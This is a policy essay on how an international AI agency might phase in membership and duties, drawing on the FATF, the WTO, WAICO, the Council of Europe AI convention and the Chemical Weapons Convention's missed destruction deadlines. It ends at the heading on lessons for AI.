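On paper, the plan moves from one phase to the next on set dates. But the first phase depends on governments agreeing to a treaty, and no organisation can make them do that within two years. The dates are more useful in the second phase, when the agency has to hire staff and run pilot programmes. They are mainly a schedule for building the institution, so every phase could begin on time even if a member state had not registered its chips.

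Christoph mentions "phased entry options" as one way to win over hesitant countries. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the project, the major AI powers would also have guaranteed seats on the executive council, like the permanent members of the UN Security Council. These seats might persuade them to join, but the other members would then have less to offer them in return for accepting stricter duties later.

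A seven-year plan also needs limits that will still make sense when it ends. Christoph's technical thresholds for AGI include training runs of more than 1,000 petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, so the threshold is about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of the limit in the MIRI draft. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took more than three times as much computing and was not close to AGI. A moratorium based on this threshold would cover many ordinary models, so the organisation would have to revise the threshold before enforcing anything.

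### A pause that depends on a verdict

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty whose strictest duty would depend on a judgment by AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to make sure that its development paused. Other duties would apply from the beginning to every model above a computing threshold set by the institutes. (The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed put their lowest thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP.) The institutes or other public bodies would evaluate these models at intervals during development, with access to their inner workings. Accredited private auditors would examine the developers' security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing their customers used.

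The company in the example could continue its run after the state joined, while testers checked the model. This makes signing much easier for a government, particularly one that doubts the danger. Sceptical and worried governments could accept the same text, because each would expect the tests to prove it right.

The weak point is judging from test results whether a system is safe or dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation is an immature science, and the UK institute wrote in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe. Evidence of danger is also difficult to interpret, since a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a beginner make a biological weapon. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to design tests whose results would clearly justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether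 non-experts could make such a weapon with a model's help.

The proposal does not make clear how to treat the many models that will be neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. It says that institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the pause follows when institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. If an institute is unsure, a developer can argue that training may continue. Negotiators could fix this by requiring a pause whenever an institute has not been convinced by a set date.

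The institutes also belong to governments. Some tests need security clearance and deep access to the model, so an institute may be able to run them only on models developed in its own country. An American body might have to stop an American company while a Chinese competitor carried on, or the reverse. The pause applies only to the model that failed, so a similar model elsewhere could continue until its own institute reached the same conclusion.

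### Stages that never end

If no date or trigger ends a stage, it can last indefinitely without anyone breaking a promise. A government whose companies are ahead may be content with yearly disclosures, because it learns what its rivals are doing while its own companies continue training. Since the next stage needs its consent, it can delay that stage by prolonging the talks. Officials can meanwhile cite the talks as proof that they are dealing with the problem.

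In arms control, voluntary first steps have not always led to binding ones. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectorate. Scher and colleagues note that its members rely on review conferences every five years to strengthen it through non-binding confidence-building measures. Members negotiated a protocol on inspections for more than six years, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the voluntary measures continued without leading to inspections.

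Defenders of a staged approach can reply that the realistic alternative may be no agreement at all, and that governments would still know more about each other's AI programmes even if they never went beyond disclosure. That is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but it doesn't justify leaving the next step undefined. Disclosure alone would also do little to reassure people who think superintelligence could arrive within a few years, because keeping an accurate record of chips doesn't prevent anyone from using them to build it.

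It is better for the first agreement to specify what ends each stage and starts the next. Relying on a new negotiation is the weakest option, because any state whose consent is needed can block it. Moving on when a specified event occurs ties the schedule to developments in AI, but somebody has to declare that the event has occurred. A fixed date requires no such judgement, but it may arrive before inspectors are ready, leaving states with a limit they cannot check.

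Negotiators could combine a date with an event. The parties might agree that a limit on training will start after two years, or sooner if any government gives notice of a training run above a certain size. Disclosures made in the early stage could then trigger the next one. A government could still withhold notice to avoid triggering the limit, so the fixed date would be needed as a backstop.

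## The case for a waiting status before full membership

Negotiators can also grant each state full membership when it is ready, instead of on a fixed date for everyone. A state would remain an observer or provisional member until it met the agency's standard, and only then receive a vote and the full benefits of membership. Supporters want to use those benefits as an incentive to comply, because an agency that grants market access, chips and a vote on the first day has little left to offer a government that is slow to register its chips. A waiting status also prevents a state that is not ready from voting on its own deadline.

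The main objection is that a state has few duties while it waits for full membership. The company in the running example could finish its training run while its government was only attending meetings.

### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify jurisdictions, not companies or projects. The IAIO would assess national regulators, which would still supervise the companies.

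A state is certified only after it has written the international standards into its own law and shown that it can reliably enforce them. Assessors would probably look at results as well as statutes. Trager and colleagues sketch one possible standard, which would require separate licences for developing models above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, for companies that train large models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centre operators would have to account for every such chip they bought from the manufacturers.

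The state in the running example would fail on the chips, since half of them are missing from the register. The training run would not necessarily disqualify the state, because developers need a licence at 10^24 FLOP, whereas the MIRI draft bans training at that threshold. But developers have to submit their plans before they start, and this run began two months ago. The regulator would have to decide whether to license the run late or stop it.

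Until a state has a certificate, certified states would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from its territory, and they could refuse to sell it advanced chips. These are serious penalties for a country with a large technology industry, but they work slowly. A chip embargo doesn't remove the chips a company already has, and because an uncertified state has no obligations to the IAIO, no rule would require it to pause a training run.

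The IAIO would cover only civilian AI, because Trager and colleagues expect arms control to take longer and do not want to delay civilian rules for it. A state could therefore run a military project of any size and still hold a certificate.

### No provisional certificate

The plan by Trager and colleagues includes no provisional certification and no set period for repairing faults. The IAIO would certify states that "achieve and maintain full compliance", so a government that had finished nine tenths of the work would be in the same position as one that had not started. The nearest thing to a transition period is in a stricter version of the plan, which requires a state to write the import and export restrictions into its own law to be certified, but only "after some lead time", the length of which is not given. The delay would apply only to these restrictions, not to the safety standards.

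Trager and colleagues suggest practical help for states: the IAIO could monitor companies for any state that asked, while the state itself imposed any penalties. They expect some governments to choose this because it would get them into the international market sooner than building their own regulator. They also cite an example from civil aviation. After the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train local staff and help resolve a serious safety concern.

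An all-or-nothing certificate is also awkward to withdraw. If an auditor found a minor fault in a large certified economy, withdrawal would disrupt a great deal of trade, and the other members might prefer to overlook the fault. American aviation regulators have a milder option. When they judge that a country's safety oversight falls below ICAO standards, its airlines can usually keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer scrutiny, but cannot add new ones. An AI agency could similarly let a state keep its chips but not buy more while it fixes a fault.

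### Whether exclusion would hurt enough

Exclusion from a small market is a weak threat. If three medium-sized countries founded the IAIO, an outsider could ignore it and trade with everyone else. The incentive to join becomes strong only when most large markets are members, so the first members would have to join for other reasons. Trager and colleagues recognise that the same weakness applies when members leave, since in the stricter version the exit of a few key markets could set off a cascade of departures.

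Some evidence suggests that trade pressure works. Trager and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their intended effects. They also note that the European Union's data protection law, which foreign companies had to follow to keep their European customers, influenced company policies and regulation in at least 120 countries. But the legal scholar Jianyun Huang observes in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that the EU's AI Act has so far failed to change international practice in the way its supporters hoped.

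Trager and colleagues separate a state's say in governance from its access to markets. They suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, and do not require certification for a seat. A leading AI power could therefore help write a standard that it did not yet meet. This weakens the waiting status considerably but may be unavoidable, since neither the United States nor China is likely to accept standards that others wrote without it.

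### Five years from observer to member

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, is one of the models for the IAIO. It requires countries to spend time as observers before they become members. The members first decide whether a country is important enough to the financial system to invite. Its government then commits in writing to the FATF's standards and attends as an observer. An evaluation should begin within three years. The assessors check the country's laws and how well they work in practice, and the members admit the country if they are satisfied with the result.

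Indonesia is the most instructive recent case, because the FATF blacklisted it from 2001 to 2005. It became an observer in June 2018. The pandemic delayed its evaluation, and the assessors visited in 2022. The members discussed their report in February 2023 and admitted Indonesia that October, a little over five years after it became an observer.

At the same February meeting, the members put South Africa on the "grey list" of countries with weak controls. South Africa had been a member since 2003, and Turkey, a member since 1991, was already on the list. Indonesia was not on it but still had to wait for membership. Meeting the standard on entry evidently does not guarantee that a country will still meet it twenty years later, so an agency also needs a way to deal with members that fall below it. The grey list does this quite well. A listed country agrees to an action plan with dates, and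 the FATF removes it from the list once it has completed the plan. Trager and colleagues mention the list as the FATF's version of certification, but their proposal has no equivalent of the grey category.

A country gains little by remaining an FATF observer, because the standards apply to it anyway. The FATF and its regional partner bodies assess more than 200 jurisdictions, most of which will never be FATF members, and a bad result can make foreign banks wary of doing business there. Observers therefore face much of the same pressure as members. According to Trager and colleagues, 76% of countries complied with the FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. That rise is better evidence for assessment and listing than for observer status, and Trager and colleagues caution that it is hard to measure whether money laundering itself has declined.

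The FATF also chooses its candidates, inviting countries that it wants as members and that have promised to comply. The usual outcome of its waiting status is therefore weak evidence of how a reluctant government would behave under a similar arrangement.

### Decades as an observer

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is less selective, and its observer stage is much slower. A government can become an observer to learn about the organisation and prepare to join. Every observer except the Holy See must begin accession talks within five years.

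At the end of 2024, more than a dozen WTO observers had membership applications that had been open for 20 years or longer. Algeria applied in 1987, Belarus in 1993, and Sudan and Uzbekistan in 1994, all under the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). None of them had broken the five-year rule, because it sets a deadline for starting accession talks but not for finishing them.

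Not all these governments were content to wait. A newcomer to the WTO negotiates its terms of entry with the existing members, any of which can ask for lower tariffs or new laws in return for its consent. In practice the members decide by consensus, so one of them can hold up an application for reasons unrelated to trade. Iran applied in 1996, and the United States blocked the start of talks until 2005. War and weak administration slowed other applications.

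China's accession, the WTO's great success, took a long time. China became an observer at the GATT in the early 1980s, applied for full participation in 1986 and entered the WTO in December 2001. Its government revised thousands of laws and regulations as part of the process. To gain secure access to the world's largest markets, China accepted changes that it would not have made for a seat at the meetings alone.

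The FATF compares each candidate with a published standard, while WTO members bargain with each candidate. If members of an AI agency could bargain over each entry, a rival could hold up a country's access to chips to win concessions on something else. A published standard would make this harder. It would also help to defend the trade restrictions in the IAIO proposal. Trager and colleagues think international trade law permits such restrictions if they protect safety and do not discriminate arbitrarily. A state that had met every published requirement but still had no certificate could reasonably call its exclusion arbitrary.

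### The open door in Shanghai

Li Qiang, the Chinese premier, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. At the time, Xu (2025), a commentator for the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, described a tiered and phased path to membership. The signed agreement is simpler. Representatives of 29 states signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and their countries became founding members, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

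Eight more states, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed after the ceremony, on 30 and 31 July, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records. By November there were 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

The rules on membership are short. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who examined the agreement article by article, reports the following:

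- Any state can become a member, and the agreement lists no criteria or requirements.
- The Council, the decision-making body in which the members meet, approves applications.
- The agreement enters into force after three ratifications.
- A member can withdraw with at least one year's notice and still owes its unpaid contributions.

The Council can also grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an overview by SESEC, a European standards office in China.

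WAICO gave 38 states the title of founding member without making them wait until its founding agreement was binding. China was the first of them to approve the agreement. The Standing Committee of its National People's Congress did so on 6 November (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). At least two other states still had to ratify the agreement before it could enter into force.

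The low number of ratifications also gives the first states to join a lot of power. Magliveras calculates that if WAICO began work with only three members, two would be enough for a quorum. A handful of governments could then decide on applications and observers for an organisation open to the whole world.

WAICO can do without a waiting status because it requires little of its members. Its functions are civilian and include training, matching countries that need AI technology with suppliers, and coordinating policy and technical standards. Members pay annual contributions. Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), citing Chinese state television, reported that joining would bring no unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development. The government in the running example could join immediately, without stopping the training run or finding any chips.

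Observer status at WAICO is therefore not a step towards membership. A government would choose it mainly for political reasons, for instance to follow the work without endorsing an organisation that China leads. Some Europeans worry about such endorsements. Researchers at CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, think Serbia's founding membership gives WAICO early legitimacy, and want Europe to watch which states follow.

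### What can be said for admitting everyone

The WAICO agreement allows countries to participate regardless of their values or system of government, according to Developing Telecoms' *China calls for cooperation on AI with foundation of WAICO*. This appeals to governments that have waited years to join other organizations. Seven of the 37 countries on SESEC's list of members (Algeria, Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Serbia, Sudan and Uzbekistan) were still WTO observers at the end of 2024. All seven signed the agreement within about two weeks of its opening.

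Early entry could also help safety, because a country inside an organisation can report incidents, receive training and join discussions about standards long before it has a competent regulator. Huang wants a WAICO with more powers than the one states have founded, including powers to monitor compliance, and would add duties gradually through protocols to a framework treaty.

ICAO provides a precedent for admitting states that do not meet every standard. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a member must notify the organisation if it departs from one of ICAO's standards. Huang credits this modest rule with creating a culture of compliance, because every member can see where the others fall short. An AI agency could admit the state in the running example on the same terms and publish that half its chips were unregistered.

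However, disclosure is a weaker remedy for a training run than for an airport. Airlines and foreign regulators can avoid an unsafe airport once they know about it, but people in other countries can't avoid the effects of a dangerous AI model just because its developer's government has admitted that the training broke the rules. And ICAO's rule has helped partly because national regulators can ban airlines from countries that fall short.

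Adding duties later is also difficult. The WAICO Council decides by consensus where it can and otherwise by a two-thirds majority, so the states that would have to follow stricter rules also vote on them. Many joined on the understanding that membership would not constrain them. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities and asks how WAICO will balance building capacity with setting standards. WAICO will probably favour training programmes over standards, because training offers these governments something they want immediately.

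### Observers who helped write the rules

Non-member countries took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention alongside the Council's 46 member states, which gave them more influence than observers usually have. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, an article on the signing in September 2024, lists Australia, Canada and Mexico among the observers that had helped negotiate the text but had not yet signed it. The United States, also an observer, signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025.

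Non-member states that helped negotiate the Council of Europe convention could sign it without the unanimous consent that other non-members need. Its preamble refers to extending cooperation to other states that share the same values, a condition that WAICO deliberately avoids. A state can still sign both, as Georgia has.

The observers' influence helped to soften the treaty. During the talks the United States pressed for weaker duties on private companies, and the final text lets each party choose how to address the risks that companies create. The United States has not ratified the treaty, and according to Magliveras no state had done so by August 2026. The members of the Council of Europe could reply that a stricter text would have achieved even less without American support, and that nobody can say whether the United States would have signed such a text.

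This is probably the most worrying precedent for an AI agency. A government with a leading AI industry could spend years as an observer, persuade the members to raise a FLOP limit or shorten the list of sites that inspectors may visit, and then decline to join. The members would have made these concessions to win over a state that still wasn't bound by the agency's rules.

### Making the waiting room worth leaving

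An observer that can comply will move up only if

value of membership − cost of complying > value of observer status

The benefits that attract states to observer status can also keep them from becoming full members. Suppose a government puts the value of membership at 10, the burden of complying at 6 and the value of observer status at 3. Membership is worth a net 4, which is more than observer status, so the government becomes a full member. If the members then try to attract more observers by giving them access to chips, and the value of observer status rises to 5, the same government would remain an observer.

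The most obvious benefit for observers is information, which can be very valuable in AI. Trager and colleagues warn that states with less advanced industries may try to learn technical secrets through an international organisation, as some are believed to have done at the IAEA. Even a standard can reveal technical information, because officials setting a sensible FLOP limit need to know how much the best algorithms can achieve with a given amount of computing. An agency could admit observers to general meetings but not to technical committees. Trager and colleagues also suggest that the IAIO could consider a standard that a state recommends without explaining the technical reasons, although other members might find it less convincing.

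The members can also attach stricter conditions to observer status. They could require an observer to make a first declaration of its chips, report serious incidents and accept a standstill, with no training above the limit and no growth in its stock of chips until it joins. The company in the running example would then have to pause its training run on the day its government became an observer. Some governments would refuse and stay outside, where they would have no obligations to the members. But a government that will not pause one training run in return for a seat is unlikely to accept a permanent limit a year later, and the members would learn this before giving it any influence over the rules.

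Most countries would give up nothing under a standstill, because they have no company capable of such a run. They lack trained staff and money, and a longer wait would not help with either. The IAIO's offer to monitor companies on a state's behalf suits them better, since they could be certified without first building their own regulator.

An agency that limited frontier training would need the United States and China from the start, and nobody could make them wait. The G7 countries founded the FATF without first passing an evaluation, and the first members of an AI agency would probably do the same. The agency could use a waiting status to discipline states that join later, but the founders would have to come into compliance as full members, under deadlines they had agreed among themselves.

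## How the chemical weapons deadlines worked out

The founders of the Chemical Weapons Convention set themselves deadlines of this kind. The United States and Russia, which owned nearly all the chemical weapons that members would declare, joined in 1997 and promised to destroy everything within ten years. Both missed the deadline, as did the other four states it covered, and the United States finished sixteen years late. But on 7 July 2023 workers in Kentucky destroyed a rocket, and the OPCW (2023) confirmed that it was the last weapon in any stockpile members had declared by then.

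### What stopped on the first day

Only the destruction of old weapons and plants was phased. Under the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the other main duties begin within three months of the treaty entering into force for a state.

| When | What the state must do |
| --- | --- |
| First day | Never use, make, acquire or transfer chemical weapons; stop all work at production plants except closing them down |
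| Within 30 days | Declare all weapons, stores and production plants, with a general plan for destroying them, and then admit inspectors immediately |
| Within 90 days | Close every production plant |
| Within 1 year | Begin destroying empty munitions and weapons based on less dangerous chemicals |
| Within 2 years | Begin destroying the most dangerous weapons, such as those filled with sarin, VX or mustard agent |

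In its declaration, the government has to give each store's coordinates, a site diagram, the number and size of the munitions and the weight of the chemicals. It also has to list every production plant that has existed since 1946, including those that have closed.

Article I forbids members to "stockpile or retain" chemical weapons. On its own, this ban would put any owner in breach on the day it joined, like the state with the unfinished training run. The destruction timetable solves this problem, because an owner that declares its weapons and destroys them on schedule complies with the treaty.

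A state can't improve its chemical weapons while they await destruction. It has to secure its stores and may take weapons out only to destroy them. It may maintain the weapons under the inspectors' supervision, but it may not replace the chemical fill or change the design.

### Dividing up the ten years

The Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. For the most dangerous weapons, its annex on verification set three interim milestones and a final date:

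- 1% by April 2000
- 20% by April 2002
- 45% by April 2004
- everything by April 2007

Owners had only five years for empty munitions and for weapons based on other chemicals, and had to destroy them in equal yearly amounts.

The slow start gave owners time to build and test their destruction plants. The negotiators also wanted no state to feel less secure while it disarmed, a principle they called "levelling out". Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, a difference of 12,000. If both had destroyed 45% on time, Russia would have had 22,000 tonnes left and the United States 15,400, a difference of 6,600.

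A state must begin destroying its chemical weapons within two years of the day the treaty binds it, but the deadline for finishing was the same date for every state. Libya joined in January 2004, so it had a little over three years to finish, while the founding members had ten. The MIRI draft leaves unclear whether its 120 days run from a single date for all states or from the day the treaty binds each one. The Convention avoids this ambiguity by using "enters into force for it" when it means the individual state.

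An owner that expected to miss an interim milestone had to ask for an extension at least 180 days ahead. The next milestone did not move, so the owner also had to explain how it would catch up. To extend the final deadline, it had to apply by April 2006, a year in advance. Members could grant only the shortest extension necessary, and "in no case" one that ended more than 15 years after the Convention entered into force, which meant 29 April 2012. During an extension of the final deadline, the owner had to report every 90 days. It also paid for the destruction and, unless the Executive Council (the OPCW's 41-member governing body) decided otherwise, for the inspections.

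The milestones gave early warning that Russia would miss the final deadline. Russia needed an extension for the first milestone and did not destroy 1% of its stockpile until 2003, which left four years for the other 99%.

### Who finished when

The tonnages and dates up to 2013 in the table below come mainly from *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2014 paper in an American law journal. The final dates are for the most dangerous weapons.

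| State | Bound since | Declared stock (tonnes) | Final date after extensions | Finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Albania | 1997 | 16 | April 2007 (no extension) | July 2007 |
| South Korea | 1997 | about 2,000 (estimate) | December 2008 | July 2008 |
| India | 1997 | about 2,000 (estimate) | April 2009 | March 2009 |
| Libya | 2004 | about 1,400 | April 2012 | Most dangerous weapons in 2014, the rest by January 2018 |
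| Russia | 1997 | about 40,000 | April 2012 | September 2017 |
| United States | 1997 | about 28,000 | April 2012 | July 2023 |
| Iraq | 2009 | Unknown quantity in two bunkers | None | 2018 |
| Syria | 2013 | about 1,300 | Mid-2014 | January 2016, for what it had declared by then |

Extensions worked for South Korea and India, which both finished destroying their chemical weapons before their extended deadlines. The members granted India's extension in OPCW's *Request by India for an Extension of the Deadline* (2006), on condition that it finish by 28 April 2009. OPCW's *Request by a State Party for an Extension of the Final Deadline* (2006) refers to South Korea only as "a State Party".

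Albania joined the Convention in 1994, before it was in force, but acknowledged its 16-tonne chemical weapons stockpile only in 2003. Two days before the destruction deadline, its government told the Executive Council that it would be late. Its incinerator had reportedly burned out. Albania never applied for an extension, so it was technically in breach of the treaty, but it finished destroying the stockpile that July.

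Libya's destruction work stopped in February 2011, when a heating unit broke down. Libya had by then destroyed about half of its most dangerous weapons. UN sanctions then kept out the spare parts, and civil war broke out. The members moved Libya's deadline to 29 April 2012 in OPCW's *Extension of the Final Deadline for the Destruction by Libya* (2011), but work did not resume until April 2013.

### Why Russia and the United States were late

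Governments once dumped unwanted chemical weapons in the sea. The Convention forbids this, as well as burying them or burning them in open pits. It also requires owners to give the "highest priority" to protecting people and the environment, so an owner that fell behind schedule could not legally catch up by compromising safety. Each owner had to build special plants, test them and persuade people living nearby to accept them.

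Russia's main problem was money. Its economy was in crisis in the 1990s, and it depended partly on foreign help. In 2002 the G8 leaders promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years for a programme against weapons of mass destruction that included destroying chemical weapons.

The United States could pay for its programme, which cost tens of billions of dollars, but it faced more local difficulties. Federal law prevented the army from moving the weapons across state lines, so it needed a plant at each storage site. Residents near several sites feared the smoke from incinerators. In Kentucky and Colorado, opponents persuaded Congress to require other methods, which engineers then had to develop. The Kentucky plant did not destroy its first weapon until 2019.

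The percentage of tonnes destroyed is a poor guide to the remaining work if a country leaves its hardest sites until last. At the end of 2011, according to the OPCW's annual report, Russia had destroyed 60% of its most dangerous weapons and the United States 90%. That left Russia with about 16,000 tonnes and the United States with about 2,800. Russia destroyed the rest in less than six years, while the United States needed more than eleven.

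The OPCW's director-general told members in 2011 that the negotiators had not anticipated the reasons for the delay. Most governments blamed technical and economic problems, not unwillingness, according to a briefing by CBW Events, a group that follows chemical and biological weapons. That is plausible, because neither country had much military use for the old weapons, and the United States had begun destroying its own in 1990, before the Convention existed.

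### What the members did in 2011

By late 2011 Russia, the United States and Libya had all told the OPCW that they would miss the final date. The treaty allowed no more extensions. Members could have tried to amend it, or treated the delay as non-compliance, which can lead to a suspension of rights or a referral to the United Nations. The Executive Council did not think penalties were viable. The members instead used a general power to decide on any matter within the scope of the treaty.

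They adopted OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), which left the deadline as it was and set out what would happen once the three states had missed it:

- They had to finish "in the shortest time possible".
- Each had to submit a detailed plan with its own "planned completion date".
- Each had to report at every regular session of the Executive Council and to the yearly conference of all members.
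- OPCW officials and Council members would visit the destruction programmes.
- The owners would go on paying for the work and the inspections.

No penalty followed. The members recorded that the delay had nothing to do with the three states' commitment to the treaty. Iran voted against the decision. According to *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, it wanted the members to recognise the delay as non-compliance, report it to the UN and set a short, fixed period for finishing. Iran had its own quarrel with the United States, but its objection was legally sound, because the treaty's wording was "in no case" and the members had replaced a binding date with dates that the owners chose.

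The new dates were at least realistic. The United States committed to finishing by 30 September 2023, as Israel National News reported, and finished twelve weeks early. When it made that commitment, its engineers had already designed the plants and knew how long the work would take, which the negotiators of the early 1990s could not have known.

### States that joined after 2007

Under Article IV of the Convention, a state that joins after the ten-year deadline must destroy its chemical weapons "as soon as possible". The Executive Council decides the order of destruction and the procedures for "stringent verification".

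The rule can be applied leniently or strictly. When Iraq joined in 2009, the remains of its old arsenal were in two bunkers that American and allied aircraft had bombed in 1991, and nobody could safely enter them to count the weapons. Iraq had not begun destroying the weapons by the end of 2011, but it was not in breach because it had no fixed deadline. It finished in 2018. For Syria, the Council used the same rule to impose a timetable of months.

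### Syria in 2013

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes against Bashar al-Assad's government. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria acceded to the Convention on 14 September.

The treaty would not enter into force for Syria until 14 October, but the government promised to apply it provisionally. On 27 September, the Executive Council adopted the timetable and the UN Security Council endorsed it in a binding resolution. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, almost two weeks before Syria was formally a party.

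Syria had to destroy its production equipment by 1 November 2013 and eliminate all its weapons in the first half of 2014. It met the first deadline. The last of its declared chemicals left the country on 23 June 2014, several months behind an interim schedule, and other countries finished destroying them in January 2016. This was still far quicker than the ten years the Convention's founding members had given themselves. Most of the material was in bulk containers rather than shells, which made it easier to handle. Syria did not have to build destruction plants because other governments took the material away and destroyed much of it on an American ship. The Security Council had to authorise the removal because the Convention forbids members to transfer chemical weapons to anyone.

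But the timetable covered only what Syria had declared, and inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration. They had raised 26 issues with it since 2014 and resolved only seven by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Syria had declared 26 locations, but the inspectors have information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme.

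Assad's forces also went on using chemical weapons. In July 2020, after investigators had blamed them for attacks in March 2017, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites used for those attacks, and to settle the open issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the members suspended several of its rights, including its vote. They had not done this to Russia or the United States, evidently because those countries were slow to destroy their weapons but kept them under inspection, while Syria hid weapons and used them.

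### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors to look for what was left. Between March 2025 and May 2026 they visited more than 20 suspected locations and concluded that Syria may have been required to declare at least four of them. They found a chemical warfare agent in buried barrels. At a site in the Aleppo area, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

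The largest find came in May 2026, when a team discovered dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals and thousands of pages of documents. UN Geneva (2026) reported that some of the rockets were the same type as those used in Ghouta. In June Syria added a production plant, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical for making nerve agents to its declaration.

The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete everything on the 2020 list first, and in May it had still completed nothing. The Council could restore the rights only because the members had changed their own condition in November 2025 to let it take progress into account. They had good reason to treat the new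 government differently from Assad's.

In August inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first destruction of Syrian chemical munitions that the OPCW had verified since 2014. The American delegate told the Security Council that the bombs were empty (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). In early November a team identified what inspectors believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

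The search may never be complete. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, does not expect a 100% accurate declaration. Katoub partly blamed Israeli air strikes, some of which hit chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall. The OPCW also had to withdraw its team in March 2026 because the United States and Israel were at war with Iran.

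For eleven years, inspectors had a legal right to go anywhere relevant in Syria and strong suspicions about what the government was hiding. They found the bombs only after a new government came to power and wanted them found. This suggests that a tight timetable cannot make up for an unwilling host government.

### The weapons Japan left in China

The Convention also requires a state to destroy chemical weapons that it abandoned in another country. The Japanese army left hundreds of thousands of them in China at the end of the Second World War, many of them buried. Japan had until April 2007 to remove them. The Japan Times (2006) reported that Japan and China asked for five more years because so many weapons were still in the ground, and the OPCW agreed.

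Japan also missed the 2012 deadline and later ones. In a statement that the OPCW (2022) published, China said that Japan was about to miss a deadline for the fourth time. The two countries then agreed on a new deadline of the end of 2027 for Japan to destroy the weapons buried at Haerbaling, the largest burial site, and all those declared to the OPCW before the end of 2022.

The OPCW (2017) counted about 56,000 items found at more than 90 places and estimated that another 330,000 lay at Haerbaling. By April 2025 Japan had recovered around 150,000 and destroyed about 120,000, according to Chinese foreign ministry figures in China Daily. If the estimate for Haerbaling is right, Japan had destroyed less than a third of the total after 28 years.

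In November 2026 China warned that Japan might also miss the 2027 date, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. The Chinese delegation said that Japan had cut its budget for the work by 22% this year. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has argued that abandoned weapons differ from stockpiles, which is why the Convention has special provisions for them. This argument has some merit, because an owner with a stockpile knows how many shells it has and where they are, whereas Japan has to look for weapons that its soldiers buried over 80 years ago in another country. But the difficulty of finding the weapons doesn't explain a budget cut a year before the deadline.

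### Failure or success

Critics of the deadlines have a strong case. All six states missed the ten-year deadline, and three also missed the treaty's final deadline, the United States by more than eleven years. None faced a penalty for being late. A government that signs an arms control treaty today could reasonably conclude that the other members will tolerate a long delay if the late state is powerful and reports on its progress.

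Seven countries had declared roughly 71,500 tonnes of chemical weapons by the end of 2011, and inspectors have since confirmed the destruction of all of them. A Pentagon official, William LaPlante, called this the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction. The deadlines probably contributed, even though the countries missed them. Governments had to defend their lack of progress to the other members every few months, and supporters of destroying the weapons could cite the deadline when arguing for funding.

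The word "declared" matters, as Syria shows. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed the end of Russia's declared stock, a former spy was poisoned in Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain concluded that Russia was behind the attack, which Russia denies. If Britain is right, Russia had kept or made a chemical weapon that it had not declared and that no destruction deadline covered.

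The favourable reading fits the declared weapons better. Production had stopped, inspectors watched the stores, and the owners could not improve what was in them, so the delay was very expensive but did little harm to security. People near the stores might disagree, since they lived with ageing munitions for longer. The timetable made no difference to hidden weapons.

### What this means for AI

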